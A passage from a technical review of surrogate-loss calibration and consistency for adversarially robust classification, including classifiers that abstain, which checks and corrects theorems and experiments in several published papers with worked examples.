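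The sigmoid is unaffected because φ(α) + φ(−α) keeps falling as the score moves away from zero, so a longer range of scores always helps. The same is true, up to the score k, of the ramp loss that falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at k. It is calibrated for linear classifiers when k > γ under either definition. (*A Finer Calibration Analysis* gives the condition as k > 1, but its own theorem implies k > γ, which is what the NeurIPS version has.)

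The 2020 paper also stated its negative result for the class of all measurable functions. The wrong minimum does not invalidate the result for that class, but the choice of target loss limits what it shows. The target loss was 1 whenever yα ≤ γ, which equals the robust 0-1 loss only for linear classifiers with unit-norm weights. The result was therefore not about attacks on flexible classifiers, and the corrected paper covers only linear ones. The 2020 paper's claim that calibrated losses are consistent was a separate mistake.

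Some of the experiments also changed. In the 2020 simulation, the robust error under both the hinge and the logistic loss stayed above the best possible value. Awasthi and colleagues could not reproduce this overall pattern on their own data and traced the difference to an incorrect calculation of the best possible value. Bao and colleagues replaced the simulation, and in the new one the robust error under the hinge loss comes close to that value on one of two datasets. In their illustration with two normally distributed classes, the share of inputs vulnerable under the hinge loss fell from 24.8% in the 2020 version to 10.4% in the corrected one.

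The MNIST results are the same in both versions, but their interpretation differs. In the 2020 version, they compared two losses treated as calibrated, the ramp and the sigmoid, with two convex losses. Under the standard definition, the sigmoid is the only calibrated loss of the four.

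## Calibration for classifiers that abstain under attack

Pseudo-calibration reappeared in 2024, when Shah and colleagues studied which surrogate losses are calibrated for a linear classifier that may abstain. Their paper states both the standard definition and the pseudo version, and its proofs mix the two. One theorem characterises the calibrated losses, two others show that whole families of losses are not calibrated, and the paper proposes two losses that might be. The characterisation is wrong for a range of posteriors. Both negative results are true, but one of the proofs fails and needs replacing. These checks are not taken from a published source, so they include every step.

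### The target loss, score by score

For a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, an attack shifts both steps of the abstention loss to the right by γ. Averaging over the two labels gives a conditional risk with five possible values. The table assumes that ρ is at least γ, and its last column uses the running example (ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.1, d = 0.2).

| Score α | Outcome under the worst attack | Conditional risk | At η = 0.6 |
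|---|---|---|---|
| Above ρ + γ | Answers +1 | 1 − η | 0.40 |
| Above ρ − γ, up to ρ + γ | Abstains if the label is +1, answers wrongly if it is −1 | ηd + (1 − η) | 0.52 |
| From −(ρ − γ) to ρ − γ | Abstains | d | 0.20 |
| From −(ρ + γ) to just under −(ρ − γ) | Answers wrongly if the label is +1, abstains if it is −1 | η + (1 − η)d | 0.68 |
| Below −(ρ + γ) | Answers −1 | η | 0.60 |

Scores within γ of ρ or −ρ form the threshold zone, where an attack can switch the classifier between answering and abstaining. A score in this zone is never the best choice. Near ρ, its risk is higher than the risk of a safe abstention by (1 − η)(1 − d), and higher than the risk of a safe answer of +1 by ηd.

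Chow's rule therefore still holds under attack for any input long enough to get a safe answer. In the running example, the best score is between −0.2 and 0.2 when η is between 0.2 and 0.8, above 0.4 when η is higher, and below −0.4 when η is lower.

### The characterisation and its error

Theorem 10 of Shah and colleagues gives two conditions for a margin loss φ to be calibrated to this target. For an input of length r, where scores run from −r to r, they are:

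- At η = 1/2, the lowest value of C_φ(α, 1/2) over scores above ρ − γ is strictly higher than its lowest value over scores from 0 to r.
- At every η above 1/2, the lowest value of C_φ(α, η) over scores up to ρ + γ is strictly higher than its lowest value over all scores.

The surrogate's minimiser must be in the safe abstention band when the labels are equally likely, and beyond ρ + γ as soon as +1 is even slightly more likely. The paper calls this the "minima jump requirement".

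The condition for η above 1/2 contradicts the target loss. At η = 0.6, it requires a score above 0.4, which has a target risk of 0.4, while abstaining with a score near zero has a risk of 0.2. Abstaining is better until η reaches 0.8.

The mistake is in how the proof treats posteriors at which abstention is optimal. For each ε, the proof lists the scores whose target risk is at least ε above the minimum, and it includes the safe abstention scores with an excess of 1 − η − d. But by Lemma 9 of the same paper, these scores have zero excess, and 1 − η − d is the excess of answering +1. At η = 0.6 that excess is 0.2, because answering +1 has a risk of 0.4 and abstaining has a risk of 0.2. The proof handles η = 1/2 separately and correctly assigns zero excess to safe abstention there.

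No continuous loss can satisfy both conditions. Moving η from 1/2 to 1/2 + ξ changes the surrogate risk at a score α by ξ[φ(α) − φ(−α)]. Suppose that at η = 1/2 the best abstaining score has a risk at least m below that of every answering score, and that the values of φ differ by at most K. Then no risk changes by more than ξK, so the same abstaining score still has a lower risk than every answering score whenever ξ is below m/(2K), and the minimiser can't switch to an answering score as soon as η exceeds 1/2.

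The paper's plots show this. With one candidate loss, the minimiser was at the far right at η = 0.54 but close to zero at η = 0.51. Shah and colleagues lowered a steepness parameter from 3.0 to 2.65, which moved the minimiser at η = 0.51 as well. They claimed that a single value would work however small the offset, but this is impossible by the argument above. The change also made the loss worse for its purpose, because with d = 0.2, answering +1 at η = 0.51 has an expected penalty of 0.49, against 0.2 for abstaining.

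The corrected condition follows directly from the definition of calibration. At each input and each η, the lowest surrogate risk among the scores that are not target-optimal must be strictly higher than the lowest surrogate risk overall. For an input longer than ρ + γ and η of at least 1/2, this means:

- If 1/2 ≤ η < 1 − d, the scores to exclude are those with |α| > ρ − γ.
- If η = 1 − d, they are the scores below −(ρ − γ) and those above ρ − γ and up to ρ + γ. Safe abstention and a safe answer of +1 are equally good here.
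- If η > 1 − d, they are all scores up to ρ + γ.

Posteriors below 1/2 mirror these cases. Theorem 10 agrees with the corrected condition at η = 1/2 and for η above 1 − d, so for long inputs its error is confined to 1/2 < η ≤ 1 − d. In the running example, this range is 0.5 < η ≤ 0.8.

The error seems to have gone uncorrected. Shah and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2024, and it was still in its first version in September 2025. The page for the published version, in the 2025 proceedings of the Asian Conference on Machine Learning, lists no correction. Later theory has mostly studied classifiers that cannot abstain. Examples include Frank's risk bounds, the work on attacks up to 2026 that Le and colleagues review, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, which extends the negative results for worst-case convex losses to the ordinary sigmoid.

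### Convex losses fail at η = 1 − d

Theorem 11 is the claim that no differentiable convex margin loss is calibrated to this target. The paper's proof relies on the faulty condition, since it is meant to show that a convex loss cannot have its minimiser beyond ρ + γ when η is above 1/2. But at η = 0.65 the logistic loss has its minimiser at about 0.62, which is beyond ρ + γ = 0.4.

The proof makes an error when comparing slopes. At a minimiser α* inside the range of scores, the slopes satisfy η·φ′(α*) = (1 − η)·φ′(−α*). Shah and colleagues conclude that φ′(−α*) is larger than φ′(α*), which would contradict convexity. This follows only if the slopes are positive. For a decreasing loss they are negative, so the inequality reverses and there is no contradiction.

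The theorem is still true because of what happens at η = 1 − d, where the best decision changes from abstaining to answering. Suppose a convex loss φ were calibrated, and consider an input of length r > ρ + γ.

1. For η just below 1 − d, the surrogate's minimisers must be in the safe abstention band, so they are at most ρ − γ.
2. For η just above 1 − d, they must be above ρ + γ.
3. Let η approach 1 − d from each side. The surrogate risk changes continuously with η and α, so the limits of these minimisers are themselves minimisers at η = 1 − d. One is at most ρ − γ and the other is at least ρ + γ.
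4. The surrogate risk is convex in α, so every score between two minimisers is also a minimiser. That includes the whole positive threshold zone.
5. At η = 1 − d, the target risk in this zone is (1 − d)d + d, which exceeds the optimum d by d(1 − d). In the running example, the risk is 0.36 and the excess is 0.16.

So a classifier can minimize the surrogate risk at that input while its target risk is 0.16 above the lowest possible, which contradicts calibration. The argument holds even if φ is not differentiable. It also holds for inputs of length 1, so convex losses are not pseudo-calibrated either.

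The failure can be narrow, as it is for Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss, the steepened hinge designed for abstention. For scores between 0 and 1 and d = 0.2, its conditional risk is 1 + (4 − 5η)α, which rises with α when η is below 0.8 and falls when η is above it. On long inputs, the loss therefore leads to the right decision on both sides of 0.8. At exactly η = 0.8, however, the risk is 1 at every score from 0 to 1, including those in the threshold zone.

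The logistic loss does much worse with the same band. Its minimiser enters the threshold zone at η ≈ 0.55 and leaves it at η ≈ 0.60. Between 0.60 and 0.8, the classifier therefore answers even though abstaining would have a lower expected target loss. A wider band would help, because the logistic score at η = 0.8 is about 1.39, but a unit-norm linear classifier on the unit ball cannot produce that score.

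Without abstention, η = 1/2 was the difficult point for convex losses, because they are minimised there by a score of zero, which the attacker can make positive or negative. With abstention, zero is the right score at η = 1/2, and the difficult points are d and 1 − d, the posteriors at which the best decision changes. A Massart-type noise condition, which keeps η away from 1/2, would therefore not help. For Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss, one would have to keep η away from 0.2 and 0.8 and also exclude the inputs of intermediate length discussed below.

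### Losses with a single hump fail at η = 1/2

The losses that Bao and colleagues recommended for classifiers that cannot abstain have a quasi-concave conditional risk, meaning that it never falls and then rises. No such loss is calibrated once the classifier may abstain (Theorem 12). The proof uses only the case η = 1/2, where the paper's condition is correct, so the theorem holds.

At η = 1/2, the conditional risk is the same for α and −α. A symmetric curve that never falls and then rises cannot increase as α moves away from zero, so it is either constant or lowest at the largest available score. Either way, a score beyond ρ + γ minimises the surrogate risk on a long input. The target risk at that score is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

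The shifted sigmoid illustrates the conflict. The hump around zero in its conditional risk protects a classifier that must answer, but it pushes an abstaining classifier's score out of the abstention band on the inputs where it should abstain. A suitable loss needs a conditional risk that is low around zero, high in each threshold zone and, when one label is sufficiently likely, low again beyond the threshold zone on that label's side.

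### The double ramp and double sigmoid losses

One can get that shape by smoothing the two steps of the abstention loss separately. Manwani, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier*, replaced each step with a straight slope. Their double ramp loss is a continuous upper bound on the abstention loss. In the form that Shah and colleagues use, with a shift β and a width parameter μ, it is the sum of two ramps in yα:

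- a ramp that falls from d(1 + μ) at ρ − μ² + β to 0 at ρ + μ + β
- a ramp that falls from (1 − d)(1 + μ) at −ρ − μ² + β to 0 at −ρ + μ + β.

Without an attacker or a shift, minimizing the double ramp's conditional risk gives Chow's rule. *Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive Linear Programming* (Shah and Manwani, 2018) shows that the minimum over both the score and the band's width is (1 + μ) times the smallest of η, 1 − η and d, so the best decision changes at exactly η = d and η = 1 − d. The paper also proves that the excess risk under the abstention loss never exceeds the excess risk under the double ramp. It requires ρ to be at least μ(1 + μ)/2 to keep the band valid.

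The double sigmoid loss is a smooth alternative, which Shah and Manwani proposed in *Online Active Learning of Reject Option Classifiers* (2019). With a shift it is

φ(yα) = 2d·σ(yα − β − ρ) + 2(1 − d)·σ(yα − β + ρ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(μa)).

A larger μ makes the steps steeper here, but wider in the double ramp. Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) showed in *RISAN* that the unshifted version is calibrated when there is no attacker, and used it to train neural networks that abstain.

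Shah and colleagues conjecture that the shifted versions are calibrated under attack for suitable parameters. They argue that β must be at least γ, because the attack shifts the target by γ. Their evidence is a set of plots of the conditional risk at a few posteriors, such as 0.5 and 0.6. A large β moved the minimiser to the far right at η = 0.6, and a small β kept it near zero at η = 0.5. They looked for values that did both, as Theorem 10 requires. The corrected condition requires the minimiser to stay near zero at both posteriors when d = 0.2, so the plots support the small shifts that they rejected.

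Judged by the corrected condition, the double ramp can work on long inputs. Take β = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 in the running example. The surrogate risk is then exactly 1.1 times the target risk for scores from 0 to 0.1, from 0.21 to 0.39 and from 0.5 upwards:

| η | Surrogate risk at score 0 | At score 0.3 | At score 1 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.660 | 0.550 | Abstain |
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.572 | 0.440 | Abstain |
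| 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.396 | 0.220 | Either |
| 0.85 | 0.220 | 0.352 | 0.165 | Answer +1 |

The risk changes linearly between these ranges and remains strictly above the minimum at the edges of the threshold zone. For example, the risk is 0.38 at a score of 0.4 and η = 0.8. The loss therefore meets the corrected condition on every input of length 0.5 or more.

The double sigmoid is nearly, but not exactly, calibrated. With β = 0.1 and μ = 20, its minimiser on an input of length 1 switches from abstaining to answering at η ≈ 0.788 instead of 0.8, because the tails of the two sigmoids slightly raise the surrogate risk of abstaining and barely affect that of answering. Between 0.788 and 0.8 the classifier answers when it should abstain, which raises the target risk by at most 0.012 above its minimum.

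### Inputs too short for a safe answer

All of this applies only to inputs that are long enough. Since a score cannot exceed the input's length, an input of length 0.35 in the running example can never get a safe answer. Its lowest possible target risk is 0.2 for every η, because the other available scores are in the threshold zone. An input of length 0.2 or less always gets a safe abstention, so all classifiers do equally well on it.

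Lemma 9 does not account for this. It measures the target's excess over the smallest of η, 1 − η and d at every input, which is the pseudo-minimal risk. At η = 0.95 that minimum is 0.05, and it is attainable only at inputs longer than 0.4. For an input of length 0.35, a safe abstention therefore has an excess of 0.15 under the lemma, although no linear classifier could do better. Theorem 10 has the same problem. Its condition for η above 1/2 can never hold on an input no longer than ρ + γ, because it compares a minimum with itself there.

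For inputs of length greater than ρ − γ and at most ρ + γ, the correct requirement is that the surrogate's minimisers stay in the safe abstention band for every η from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. (At η = 1 a score in the positive threshold zone also has a risk of d, so only scores below −(ρ − γ) are bad.)

No strictly decreasing, continuous loss meets this requirement. As η approaches 1, the conditional risk approaches φ(α), which is lowest at the largest available score. On an input of length 0.35, that score is 0.35, which is in the threshold zone. For the double sigmoid with β = 0.1 and μ = 20, the surrogate risk on this input is lowest in that zone once η exceeds about 0.925. At η = 0.95, the surrogate risk is 0.374 at a score of 0.35 and about 0.412 at the best safe score. The corresponding target risks are 0.24 and 0.20, so minimising the surrogate adds 0.04 to the target risk.

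The double ramp avoids this failure at length 0.35 because it is flat where the double sigmoid still slopes, but it fails on slightly longer inputs. At a score of 0.45, the upper ramp has not yet reached zero, and the surrogate risk of answering is 1.1 − η. This is below the 0.22 for abstaining only when η exceeds 0.88. At η = 0.85, abstaining has the lower surrogate risk (0.22 versus 0.25), but answering has the lower target risk (0.15 versus 0.20).

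Pseudo-calibration does not rule out this failure. At η = 0.85, the pseudo-minimal surrogate risk is 0.165, which a classifier can reach only on inputs of length 0.5 or more. The lowest risk it can reach at length 0.45 is 0.22, which is 0.055 higher, so the definition places no constraint on that input for any δ below 0.055. The double ramp with these parameters is therefore pseudo-calibrated but not calibrated.

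The losses fail at different lengths, as the next table shows for η of at least 1/2.

| Loss | Length 1 | Length 0.45 | Length 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and Wegkamp's convex loss | Right except at η = 0.8 | Right except at η = 0.8 | Minimiser in the threshold zone for η above 0.8 |
| Double ramp (β = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | Right at every η | Abstains until η = 0.88 | Right at every η |
| Double sigmoid (β = 0.1, μ = 20) | Answers from η ≈ 0.788 | Abstains until η ≈ 0.833 | Minimiser in the threshold zone for η above about 0.925 |

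Better parameters cannot remove all these errors. No continuous margin loss is calibrated to this target for linear classifiers on the whole unit ball, even in the weaker, non-uniform sense that Awasthi and colleagues use. Suppose φ were such a loss.

1. Take an input of length r greater than ρ + γ. Just below η = 1 − d, the lowest surrogate risk must be in the safe abstention band. Just above, it must be at a score between ρ + γ and r. Surrogate risks change continuously with η, so at η = 1 − d the lowest risk in the band equals the lowest risk from ρ + γ to r.
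2. The lowest risk in the band does not depend on r. The lowest risk from ρ + γ to r must therefore be the same number for every r, however close r is to ρ + γ.
3. As r approaches ρ + γ, this number approaches the surrogate risk at the score ρ + γ. That score therefore also attains the lowest surrogate risk at η = 1 − d.
4. But ρ + γ belongs to the threshold zone, where the target risk is d(1 − d) above the minimum. So φ is not calibrated.

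This obstacle does not arise without abstention, because the symmetry between the two labels makes the decision change between −1 and +1 at η = 1/2 for inputs of every length. With abstention, the change at η = 1 − d depends on comparing a score near zero with a large one, and the largest available score varies with the input. Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss puts this change in the right place for every length above 0.4, but only because it is flat across the threshold zone. The double ramp has a ridge there, so the decision changes at the wrong η on inputs whose scores reach only partway down the ridge's far side.

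With β = γ, the double ramp fails only on inputs whose length is between ρ + γ − μ² and ρ + γ + μ, or 0.39 to 0.5 in the example. A smaller μ narrows this range, but it also makes the ramps steeper and leaves more of the loss flat, where gradient descent has no gradient to follow. If every input has length 1, the double ramp is calibrated without modification.

### The synthetic experiment

Shah and colleagues tested both losses on artificial points in the unit disc, with one class on each side of a vertical line through the centre. The training set had 200 points in a strip around the line and 400 outside it, equally divided between the classes. They flipped the labels of 5% of the points in the strip. The test set had the same design and half as many points.

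An initial classifier and its band were trained on clean data with the unshifted loss. Projected gradient ascent then altered some of the training points to attack that classifier, and a new classifier was trained on the result with the shifted loss. The attacks in the training data therefore target the initial classifier, not the final one. The attack budgets were 0, 0.1 or 0.2 in training and in testing, the shifts were 0, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.25, and d was 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Each result is an average over ten runs.

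The reported error is the average cost, with each abstention counted as d. The table gives some of the results for d = 0.2. Its last column is calculated from the clean cost and the clean abstention rate.

| Loss | Training budget | Shift | Cost, clean | Cost, test budget 0.2 | Abstentions, clean | Share of clean answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double sigmoid | 0 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.484 | 53% | 51% |
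| Double sigmoid | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 84% | 50% |
| Double sigmoid | 0.2 | 0 | 0.341 | 0.480 | 52% | 51% |
| Double sigmoid | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 100% | No answers |
| Double ramp | 0 | 0 | 0.451 | 0.545 | 18% | 50% |
| Double ramp | 0 | 0.25 | 0.451 | 0.545 | 17% | 50% |
| Double ramp | 0.2 | 0 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 45% | 51% |
| Double ramp | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 90% | 52% |

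Shah and colleagues conclude that shifting the losses makes classifiers more robust. The costs fall in most of the comparisons, but mainly because the classifiers abstain more. The classifier trained with the double sigmoid loss, a training budget of 0.2 and a shift of 0.1 abstains on every input, so its cost is exactly 0.2 at every test budget. No classifier, at any setting and for either loss, has a cost below d, the cost of abstaining on every input.

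When the classifiers answered, they did no better than guessing. If a classifier abstains on a share R of inputs, its error rate on the rest is (cost − dR)/(1 − R). For the unshifted double sigmoid in the first row, this is (0.338 − 0.2 × 0.53)/0.47, or about 49%. The paper lists an accuracy of 0.904 for the double ramp in the last row, but the cost and abstention rate in that row imply about 0.52.

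Guessing is a very poor result on these data. Only a third of the points are in the strip and 5% of those have flipped labels, so a classifier that used the true dividing line and never abstained would be wrong on about 1.7% of clean inputs. Its cost would be 0.017, less than a tenth of the lowest cost in either of the paper's tables. Something apparently went wrong in training or evaluation, so the experiment is not evidence for or against the two losses.

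The parameters were also a poor test of the theory. For the double ramp, the experiment used μ = 0.95, which makes each ramp about 1.85 wide. The scores of a unit-norm linear classifier on the disc span only 2, from −1 to 1. Unless training made the weights much longer than 1, this range was too narrow for the loss to have a valley around zero with a ridge on either side. Much of the loss would be close to a straight line, and shifting a straight line only adds a constant. This may be why shifts of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25 gave almost identical results, although it does not explain why a shift of 0 gave different ones after training on altered points. For the double sigmoid, the experiment used μ = 2.65, the value the paper had chosen to make the classifier answer at η = 0.51.

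## From calibration to consistency

Calibration concerns one input at a time, but training minimises a loss averaged over all inputs. A surrogate φ is consistent for a class of classifiers if, for every data distribution and every sequence of classifiers f₁, f₂, … in the class:

if R_φ(f_n) → R*_φ, then R_γ(f_n) → R*_γ.

Here R_φ and R_γ are the total surrogate and target risks, and the starred values are the lowest the class can reach. A consistent loss must be calibrated, because a distribution may put all its weight on one input, in which case the total risk equals the conditional risk. Bao and colleagues (2020) incorrectly claimed the converse for linear classifiers, that their calibrated losses are also consistent.

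### Why inputs cannot be treated separately

Suppose again that the +1s are at 0.05 and the −1s at −0.05 on a line, in equal numbers, with an attack budget of 0.1. Some function is positive throughout the ball around 0.05, and another is negative throughout the ball around −0.05, so the lowest robust risk at each input separately is 0. But both balls contain the point 0, where a single function cannot be both positive and negative, so no function has a total robust risk below 1/2.

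*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* calls this difference the minimizability gap:

M = R* − E[C*(η(x), x)].

The minimizability gap is the lowest total risk minus the average of the lowest conditional risks, and it is never negative. Steinwart's minimizability condition, introduced in 2007, in effect requires this gap to be zero. Without an attacker, and with all measurable functions allowed, the gap is zero because one can choose the score at each input separately. Restricting the class of functions can make the gap positive, and so can an attacker, as in the example.

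If φ is calibrated and its own gap is zero for some distribution, then it is consistent for that distribution:

1. Suppose R_φ(f_n) → R*_φ. Because the gap is zero, the conditional surrogate excess, averaged over inputs, tends to 0.
2. This excess is never negative, so it becomes small at nearly all inputs.
3. By calibration, the target excess also becomes small at nearly all inputs. It is at most 1 at the others, so its average tends to 0.

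The first step of the argument fails when the gap is positive, because even the best classifier then stays well above the lowest surrogate risk at some inputs. Calibration gives guarantees only for classifiers close to that minimum.

### A counterexample on the circle

Awasthi and colleagues spread inputs evenly over the unit circle and use linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1. The label is always +1 in the right half and always −1 in the lower left quarter. In the upper left quarter, it is −1 with probability 3/4. The attack budget is √2/2, about 0.71.

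If each input could have its own weight vector, the only errors would come from the noisy quarter, and the robust error would be 1/16. With a single vector w, the classifier withstands attack only on the +1s within 45° of w and the −1s within 45° of −w. These two arcs cover half the circle, so the robust error is at least 1/2. It equals 1/2 when w points 45° above the horizontal, because neither arc then overlaps the noisy quarter.

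Minimising the hinge loss gives a different direction. All scores on the circle are between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss is a straight line, so the best w points along the average of y·x, which for these data is the direction (7, 1), about 8° above the horizontal. The minimisers that Awasthi and colleagues found for the hinge, logistic, shifted ramp and shifted sigmoid losses were all between 7° and 8.2°, with robust errors of about 0.526. The shifted sigmoid is calibrated but does no better than the two convex losses. The excess error of 0.026 is small, but it would remain even with unlimited data.

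### No continuous loss is consistent for linear classifiers

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, for linear classifiers with unit-norm weights, no continuous margin loss is consistent for every distribution. One argument uses two inputs in the same direction from the origin. The longer has length 1 and label +1, and occurs with probability p. The shorter has length r > γ and label −1. If the longer input has score α, the shorter has score rα. Suppose a continuous margin loss φ were consistent.

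1. The two scores have the same sign and the labels differ, so no classifier gets both inputs right. If p < 1/2, the best robust classifiers get the shorter one right, which requires rα < −γ. By consistency, every minimiser of the surrogate risk then has α < −γ/r.
2. Let p rise to 1/2. The surrogate risk changes continuously, so at p = 1/2 it has a minimiser with α ≤ −γ/r.
3. Let r shrink to γ. Since −γ/r tends to −1, the score α = −1 minimises the surrogate risk when r = γ and p = 1/2.
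4. At α = −1 the classifier mislabels the longer input. The shorter one has score −γ, so an attacker can move it onto the decision boundary. The robust error is 1, whereas α = 1 gives 1/2, so φ is not consistent.

For these classifiers, the worst-case version of a non-increasing loss is only a shifted margin loss, so the result covers it too.

Consistency is still possible for some distributions. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers and a ramp loss that falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of k > γ. Their result requires that one linear classifier attain the lowest robust risk of any measurable function, and that one, possibly different, attain the lowest surrogate risk of any measurable function. The second condition means that a single linear classifier gives almost every input a score of at least k on the side of its more likely label. That classifier also has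 the lowest possible robust risk, so the second condition implies the first. The labels may be noisy, but inputs must have zero probability of lying closer than k to the boundary. For other classes, such as neural networks, Awasthi and colleagues also assume that the lowest robust risk in the class is zero.

In another of their simulations, with γ = 0.1, a perfect robust classifier exists, but minimizing most of the losses doesn't find it. The +1s lie on a vertical segment 0.109 to the right of the origin, running from the horizontal axis up to the unit circle. The −1s are their reflections through the origin. The weight vector (1, 0) gives yα = 0.109 at every input, which is just above γ, so the attacker can't cause a misclassification.

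| Loss | Angle between its minimiser and (1, 0) | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 78° | 7.8% |
| Shifted ramp | 78° | 7.8% |
| Shifted sigmoid | 77° | 7.8% |
| Logistic | 76° | 7.6% |
| Convex loss that is zero from 0.094 or lower | 30° | 1.1% |
| Ramp that reaches zero just above γ | 0° | 0% |

The losses in the top four rows keep falling as scores rise, so they favour a direction almost parallel to the segments, which gives most inputs a large score and a few a vulnerable one. The ramp in the last row gains nothing from scores above 0.109. (Awasthi and colleagues list the shifted ramp as calibrated, but the surrogate risks that they report imply a shift of about 0.2, which is too small for calibration at this budget. The sigmoid makes their point without it.)

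### Unrestricted functions

The abstract of the same paper says that no continuous surrogate is consistent in the adversarial setting without assumptions on the data. The theorem behind this claim covers only linear classifiers, and the claim is false for unrestricted functions.

Meunier and colleagues studied worst-case losses over all measurable functions. They prove that if the lowest robust risk is zero, every margin loss that is calibrated without an attacker, including the convex ones, is consistent under attack. In that case the two classes are far enough apart that one can choose the scores around each input without affecting the other class. For other distributions, they prove that with shifted losses such as the shifted sigmoid, a sequence of classifiers that minimises the worst-case surrogate also reaches the lowest possible error against an optimal attack fixed in advance. A real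 attacker can respond to the classifier, so this is weaker than consistency, which they left as a conjecture.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved the conjecture. Let φ be continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, with limit 0 for large scores. Its worst-case version is consistent for every distribution exactly when

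inf over α of ½[φ(α) + φ(−α)] < φ(0).

The ramp that falls from 1 to 0 meets this condition, since the left side is 1/2 and φ(0) = 1. The sigmoid with any positive shift also meets it. Convex losses never do, for the same reason that they are not calibrated.

To show that the condition is necessary, Frank and Niles-Weed give both classes the same uniform distribution on a small ball and let the attacker move any input to any other. When the condition fails, a constant score of 0 minimises the surrogate risk, and a classifier with small ripples around 0, like those described earlier, comes arbitrarily close to that minimum. The rippled classifier has a robust error of 1, while the lowest possible is 1/2.

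The proof that the condition is sufficient uses a duality theorem, which says that for any data distribution there is an optimal attack, fixed before the classifier is chosen, that forces the surrogate risk as high as an attacker who sees the classifier first can. A minimising sequence must therefore nearly minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data. Under the condition, scores near zero are never close to optimal for any η, so almost all scores on the attacked data stay at least some fixed distance c from zero. If another attack could flip the sign of many more of these scores, each flip would raise the loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c), and the fixed attack would not be close to the worst one.

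For the ramp loss there is a shorter proof, which also gives a rate. The lowest conditional risk is the smaller of η and 1 − η for both the ramp and the target, so by duality their lowest total risks under attack are equal. The worst-case ramp loss is never below the robust 0-1 loss. Subtracting the common minimum gives

R_γ(f) − R*_γ ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ,

where R_φ is the worst-case surrogate risk. A classifier within 0.01 of the lowest ramp risk is therefore within 0.01 of the lowest robust error. None of this requires a zero minimizability gap. With +1s at 0.05 and −1s at −0.05, the ramp and the target both have a gap of 1/2, and the ramp is consistent anyway.

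The results fit together once each has its class of functions attached:

| Loss | Linear, unit-norm weights | All measurable functions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain margin loss | Not consistent | Not consistent, because it ignores scores near the input |
| Worst-case convex loss | Not consistent | Consistent only for some distributions |
| Worst-case ramp or shifted sigmoid | Not consistent | Consistent for every distribution |

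Neural networks of a fixed size lie between the cases in the two columns. The theorem for measurable functions applies when the class can imitate any function, so it gives no guarantee for a particular network.

### When convex losses are consistent anyway

The counterexample with two identical classes is rather artificial. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, asks for which distributions a convex loss fails to be consistent. An adversarial Bayes classifier is a classifier with the lowest possible robust risk. Two of them are equivalent up to degeneracy if every way of labelling the points on which they disagree gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. For data with a density, the worst-case version of a typical convex loss is consistent exactly when all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy.

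Suppose the two classes are normal distributions on a line with equal variances and means of 1 and −1. The optimal classifier is unique in Frank's sense when γ < 1, so the hinge and logistic losses are consistent at the budget of 0.1 used so far. When γ is 1 or more, labelling everything +1 and labelling everything −1 are both optimal, but most mixtures of the two are not, and convex losses are not consistent. If the classes instead have the same mean and different variances, convex losses are consistent at every budget.

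Convex losses are therefore safer than the calibration results suggest. Calibration requires the right behaviour at every η, including 1/2. For a particular distribution with a density, it is enough for consistency that the altered data have η = 1/2 with probability zero under some optimal attack. It is unclear how often real data meet this condition. Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. There is also no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

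### Convergence rates and H-consistency bounds

Consistency says nothing about how small the surrogate excess has to be. Without an attacker, and under Massart's condition |2η − 1| ≥ ξ, the excess error is at most the surrogate excess divided by

φ(0) − C*_φ((1 − ξ)/2),

where C*_φ(η) is the lowest conditional risk over all scores. With ξ = 0.1, this multiplies the surrogate excess by 10 for the hinge loss and by about 200 for the logistic loss. The sigmoid with a shift of 0.5 needs no noise condition, and its factor is about 8.

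Frank's 2025 paper on risk bounds (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) extends linear bounds of this kind to worst-case losses. For losses that meet the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed, the bounds require no assumption about the data. For other losses, the noise condition must hold after an optimal attack. Another bound depends on the distribution and applies whenever a loss is consistent for that distribution, so it covers convex losses in the favourable cases above. Whether any of these bounds is the best possible remains open.

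All of them compare a classifier with the best measurable function. The H-consistency bounds in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* compare it with the best in a given class H:

R_γ(f) − R*_γ + M_γ ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R*_φ + M_φ),

where Γ is a non-decreasing function and M_γ and M_φ are the minimizability gaps. For the worst-case ramp loss and linear classifiers with a constant term of up to B, Γ(t) = t·k/min{B, k}. When B is at least k, this is simply t, and a classifier that minimises the surrogate exactly has an excess robust error of at most M_φ − M_γ. The bound therefore tolerates a gap, but it guarantees the best classifier in the class only if the surrogate's gap is no larger than the target's.

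The dissertation proves that, for worst-case convex losses and for symmetric ones such as the unshifted sigmoid, any bound on the excess robust error that depends only on the surrogate excess must be at least 1/2 everywhere. Even a surrogate excess of zero therefore cannot guarantee an excess robust error below 1/2. This holds for any function class that contains the zero function and can robustly give some input either label.

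Under Massart's condition, the worst-case hinge loss has a bound with a factor of (1 + ξ)/(2ξ) when B is at least 1. The condition applies to the clean data, which looks like a much weaker assumption than Frank's. But the gap can make the bound uninformative. With +1s at 0.05 and −1s at −0.05, the clean data have no noise, so ξ = 1 and the factor is 1. The lowest hinge risk is 0 at each input but 1 in total, so the surrogate's gap is 1, while the target's is 1/2. The bound therefore guarantees only that the excess robust error is at most 1/2 plus the surrogate excess. This is already known, because the lowest robust risk is 1/2 and the excess can never be more than 1/2.

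### Consistency with abstention

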